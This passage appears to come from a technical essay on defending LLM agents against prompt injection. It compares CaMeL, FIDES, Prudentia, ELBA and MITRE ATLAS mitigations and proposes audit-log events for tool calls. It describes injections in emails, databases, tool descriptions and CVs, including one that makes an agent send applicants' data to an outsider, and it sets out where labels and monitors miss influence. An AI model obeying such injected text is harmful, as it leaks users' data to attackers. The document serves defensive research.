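An injection in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the email. In this way, the program is like a parameterised query, where outside text can only fill a slot.

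The attacker may still control what goes into the slot. The quarantined model could return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and Willison's original design had no defence against this. CaMeL defends against it with the labels and the policy in step 5.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. But it also stops a good deal of harmless work. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on the benchmark's 97 user tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49. In 22 others, the model's program didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. CaMeL's policies blocked at least 17 tasks.

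CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that GPT-4o used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task with CaMeL as without a defence.

### FIDES and later systems

CaMeL's planner writes the whole program before any model reads the mail, so it has to anticipate every case. FIDES, a Microsoft system by Costa and colleagues, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or ask a quarantined model about it. It can also read the variable's contents, but this makes its context untrusted and restricts the tools it can use afterwards.

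FIDES policies can also depend on how much information an answer can carry. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The quarantined model first answers yes or no. A policy can let the planner see that answer, even though it comes from untrusted text, because a single yes or no is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the details and passes them directly to the calendar tool.

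In tests with GPT-4o and no policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. No attack succeeded against either once policies were added. However, Costa and colleagues had labelled a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from, so it could mislabel a field that an attacker can reach.

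The policies also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

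Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered much of the loss outside the travel tasks, but GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With FIDES and its policies, OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

#### Fewer approvals

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are unfair to agents that use labels. Many commercial agents ask for approval before every consequential action, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only when an action would break a policy. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that always asked needed 48.2 approvals on average to complete its AgentDojo tasks, while FIDES needed 18.8.

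The paper's own system, Prudentia, gives the planner the policies so that it can plan around them. Prudentia completed 59.1% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that always asked for approval.

Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of text. If a harmless email contains ten things to do, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This would suit the worker who forwards a colleague's list of tasks. An investigator could also use a log of endorsements to see who endorsed which text.

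#### Lowering the agent's privileges

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies a rule much like the one David C endorses. When a model reads untrusted data, its privileges drop to those of the data's source. The paper's system, ELBA, requires agents to write programs in Haskell and tracks labels with an existing Haskell library.

ELBA completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL did when both had their policies on. The four models tested, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, resisted all 105 of the benchmark's attacks even without policies.

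Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case, in which any part of the agent that read an injection received that injection as its task. Up to 42% of the injections succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none of the 735 injections against each model succeeded with them. But Claude Opus 4.7, for example, completed only 351 tasks under attack with the policies, compared with 523 without them.

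#### Labels between agents

Labels work only if they stay attached to the text each time one agent passes it to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL. One fetched job applicants' details from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The coordinator put the database text into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction planted in the database then made the third agent email the applicants' data to an outsider.

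Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and passing the labels along. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the fix.

The same problem can arise when an agent saves something and reads it later. In the ATLAS mitigation on agent memory, AML.M0031, MITRE recommends recording the source of every update.

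### What the design patterns forbid

A developer can apply some of these restrictions without a full system of labels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, all designed to keep untrusted text that an agent has read from triggering a consequential action.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still influence |
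|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model may not read the results of its actions, and may choose only from a fixed list | The choice from the list, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results may not change the list of planned actions | The details of those actions, such as an email's text |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document may not take harmful actions or affect how the system handles other documents | The result for that document |
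| Dual LLM | The model that has tools may not read untrusted text | The values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code-then-execute | Untrusted data may not change the program | The values that the program handles |
| Context-minimization | The user's prompt may not stay in the context when the model writes its answer | The action that the prompt first asked for |

CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that planning in advance would rarely make a mail and calendar assistant less useful, because untrusted text should seldom determine which actions it takes. That is plausible when a user asks the assistant to tell colleagues about a holiday, but less so in the running example, where the assistant's job is to do what incoming messages ask.

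### AML.M0030

In October 2025, MITRE added a simpler recommendation to ATLAS, AML.M0030, to restrict an agent's tools once untrusted data enters the model's context. Depending on the possible harm, a company can block automatic tool use or require the user's confirmation. MITRE suggests that companies consider requiring confirmation every time for the most consequential actions.

To follow this rule, a company needs to know only whether the context contains untrusted content, not which values came from that content. The ordinary agent with policies in Costa and colleagues' test worked in much the same way and completed only a fifth of the Slack tasks. The mail assistant reads outside mail every morning, so a strict version of the rule would require approval for nearly everything it sent.

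AML.M0030 also implies a record of each tool call made while untrusted text was in the context. A defender could log these calls easily, but an assistant that reads outside mail would generate such a record for almost every action, harmful or not.

### The mail assistant with labels

Labeling individual values allows a more precise record. Suppose the worker, instead of telling the assistant to deal with routine requests, gives it a narrower instruction to send the signed supplier form to anyone who asks for it, using the address in their message. A privileged model turns this instruction into a program, and a quarantined model reads each message to determine whether the sender wants the form and what address they gave.

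The stranger's message could mislead the quarantined model. But the program has no step that opens the worker's other documents, so the most the stranger could get is the form. The interpreter would also detect that the address came from an outsider's message and ask the worker whether to send the form.

At that moment the interpreter could write a log entry such as this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
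| Action | Send an email |
| Argument | Recipient |
| Source of the value | An outside message, with its identifier and sender |
| How the value got there | The quarantined model extracted it |
| Source of the decision to send | The worker's request |
| Result of the policy check | Waiting for the worker's approval |

A value from an outside sender reaching the recipient field of an outgoing message is an event that could serve as an ATT&CK data component. This is an inference from the published designs, whose developers built them to block actions rather than to supply ATT&CK with telemetry.

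Some designs come close. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, checks a program before it runs. One of its rules, "no_untrusted_dm_recipient", requires every direct message to have a trusted recipient. The rule has an identifier, a description and a severity level so that security tools can use it. These fields are modelled on Sigma, an open format for sharing detection rules. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced sensitive arguments of a tool call. *APPA* (2026) combines labels with an append-only event log.

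#### How it compares with the LSASS record

The event shares much of what makes Sysmon's event 10 useful. The program's tool calls pass through the interpreter, as one process's access to another passes through the Windows kernel, so the interpreter can observe every call. The entry has a type and fields that a rule can check without interpreting the untrusted text.

The stranger also can't easily avoid the event. If only the stranger's message contains the address, the address has to get from that message to the recipient field, however the stranger words the request. But an attacker who has broken into a known supplier's account may not need a new address, in which case the event wouldn't occur.

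An ordinary agent can't produce such a precise record. When one model reads the mail and writes the tool call, the software can't tell whether the address came from the stranger or from the worker. It would have to record every recipient as untrusted, as AML.M0030 already implies. A company can install Sysmon without redesigning Windows, but it would have to change how its agent works to collect the more precise record.

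#### Influence without hostile intent

The event shows that an outsider influenced an action, but not that the outsider meant harm. A new supplier who asks for the form to be sent to a new address causes the same entry as the stranger. In Nikolaou and colleagues' example of a violation, which is also innocent, a program looks up Bob's address in a channel's messages and notifies him of a three o'clock meeting.

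CaMeL's test without attacks gives a rough idea of how common such cases are. Alerting on every task the policies blocked would have produced false alarms on at least 17 of the 97 harmless tasks, more than one in six. Those policies covered more than recipients, and ordinary office work may differ from the benchmark, but a rule based on this event alone would probably raise too many false alarms.

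A defender could combine the recipient event with the confidentiality label. If the company has marked the form as something suppliers may read, an honest request causes only the recipient event. If the agent can open other files, an attempt to send contracts to the same address would also break the rule on who may read them. An alert that required both would be much more selective, but it would still fire when an honest customer asked for a contract that nobody had labelled as shareable.

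### The cost in useful work and labour

An obvious reason not to use these systems is that their policies can block harmless tasks. Kolluri and colleagues report a loss of up to 30% on AgentDojo. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a file. Costa and colleagues found that about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks, required actions that depended on what the agent read.

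A company interested mainly in detection could log policy violations without blocking them. The policies would then no longer cause lost tasks, but hiding text from the planner still would, and the alert would arrive after the mail had been sent. Stronger models should reduce the loss from hiding text, since Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their system tended to shrink as models became more capable.

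Somebody also has to write and update the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this work, and Willison is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. But a company may not need many policies. Kolluri and colleagues consider two sufficient for most purposes: only a trusted context may lead to a consequential action, and data may go only to people allowed to read it. Labelling the data is probably more work, because every tool that returns text needs rules for who wrote which part. *APPA* lets developers add these rules gradually and tracks sources as unresolved until they have labels.

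### What labels miss

Labels can also spread until they are useless. Everything the mail assistant writes draws on something it has read, so after a few steps every value may carry every label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion". Variables and short answers slow the spread by keeping untrusted text away from the planner. The same paper suggests labels that estimate how much a source influenced a value. These would be more selective, but a rule that used them would depend on a statistical estimate, like the detectors that score a prompt.

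Careful labels may also miss some of the stranger's influence. Suppose a yes or no in the stranger's message decides whether the assistant sends a file to an address in the worker's contacts. The stranger has influenced the action, but the recipient event doesn't occur because the address is trusted. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES restricts direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents' programs, describes this guarantee as weakest where data and instructions are interchangeable, as they are for a language model.

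A correct label also doesn't help if the company trusts a source it shouldn't. CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all assume that tools and their descriptions are trustworthy. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack in which someone who maintains an approved tool changes its description, and the agent follows the new text as an instruction. Every action then looks legitimate, and the agent sends the data to a server the company had approved. Digital signatures could prove that the maintainer wrote the description, but that wouldn't help because the maintainer is the attacker. An investigator could still use the labels to find which tool the instruction came from.

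Finally, some attacks only change text. An injection could make the quarantined model return an empty summary of the morning's mail, and FIDES would show it to the worker unless a stricter policy prevented it. Costa and colleagues didn't count such attacks as successful injections, so the zero in their results doesn't cover them.

Labels don't reveal which job applicants are dishonest either. Every score depends on text that an applicant wrote, so scores for honest and dishonest CVs get the same label. For screening CVs, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list map-reduce among the suitable patterns. In this pattern, a separate model reads each CV and returns only a score, so a hidden instruction can raise that applicant's score but can't change the other applicants' scores.
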